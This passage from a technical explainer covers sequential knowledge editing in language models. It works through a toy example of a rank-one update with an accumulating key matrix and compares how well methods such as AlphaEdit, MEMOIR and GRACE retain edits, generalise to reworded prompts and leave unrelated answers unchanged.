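where A is the sum of qqᵀ over every key q that the editor has protected or edited, including the new one. This is the rank-one update with kᵀA⁻¹ in place of kᵀ/(kᵀk). As A grows, the weights move less in directions that earlier keys have used heavily.

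The formula also stops the weight from alternating endlessly between satisfying w = 1 and satisfying 2w = 4. If there is nothing else to protect, the first request gives A = 1 and w = 1. The second request raises A to 5 and adds 2 × 2/5 = 0.8 to w, giving 1.8. If the two requests kept alternating, A would keep growing and w would settle at 1.8. The loop would then converge to a weight that satisfies neither request, with outputs of 1.8 and 3.6 instead of 1 and 4.

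The method kept most edits on Qwen3-8B. As the number of CounterFact edits rose from 1,000 to 10,000, the success rate fell from 98.8 to 91.3 per cent and the MMLU score from 72.5 to 70.5 per cent. But after 10,000 edits, the model gave the new answer to reworded prompts only 49 per cent of the time. A fix loop that re-tested only the original wording would miss many of these failures.

*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* also proves upper limits on the size of the weights. The limit grows in proportion to the number of edits for methods that ignore earlier edits, grows logarithmically for methods that add earlier keys to the usual formula, and stays constant for the new method. The proof assumes that the keys and errors stay bounded, which can fail as a model approaches collapse. Limiting the size of the weights also doesn't guarantee that any particular edit survives.

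Making edits one at a time gives exactly the same result as solving for them all together only if the method edits one layer, or several layers with independent targets. Otherwise, changing an early layer alters the keys that reach later ones, so the equations change from one edit to the next.

### Keeping edits outside the original weights

Another approach leaves the original weights alone and stores the edits in an added memory, much as some network repairs send certain inputs to a patched copy. *MEMOIR* (2025) compares methods of both kinds on Llama 3, using question-and-answer facts. After 15,000 edits, AlphaEdit retained 2 per cent of them and MEMOIR's added memory 87 per cent. MEMOIR gave the new answer to 78 per cent of reworded questions and left 98 per cent of unrelated answers unchanged.

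An added memory can avoid almost all interference if it responds only to inputs very close to the stored ones, but then each edit corrects few other inputs. GRACE, an older method that looks up edits in a separate table, retained 99 per cent of the 15,000 edits and changed no unrelated answers in the test, but it answered only 28 per cent of the reworded questions correctly.
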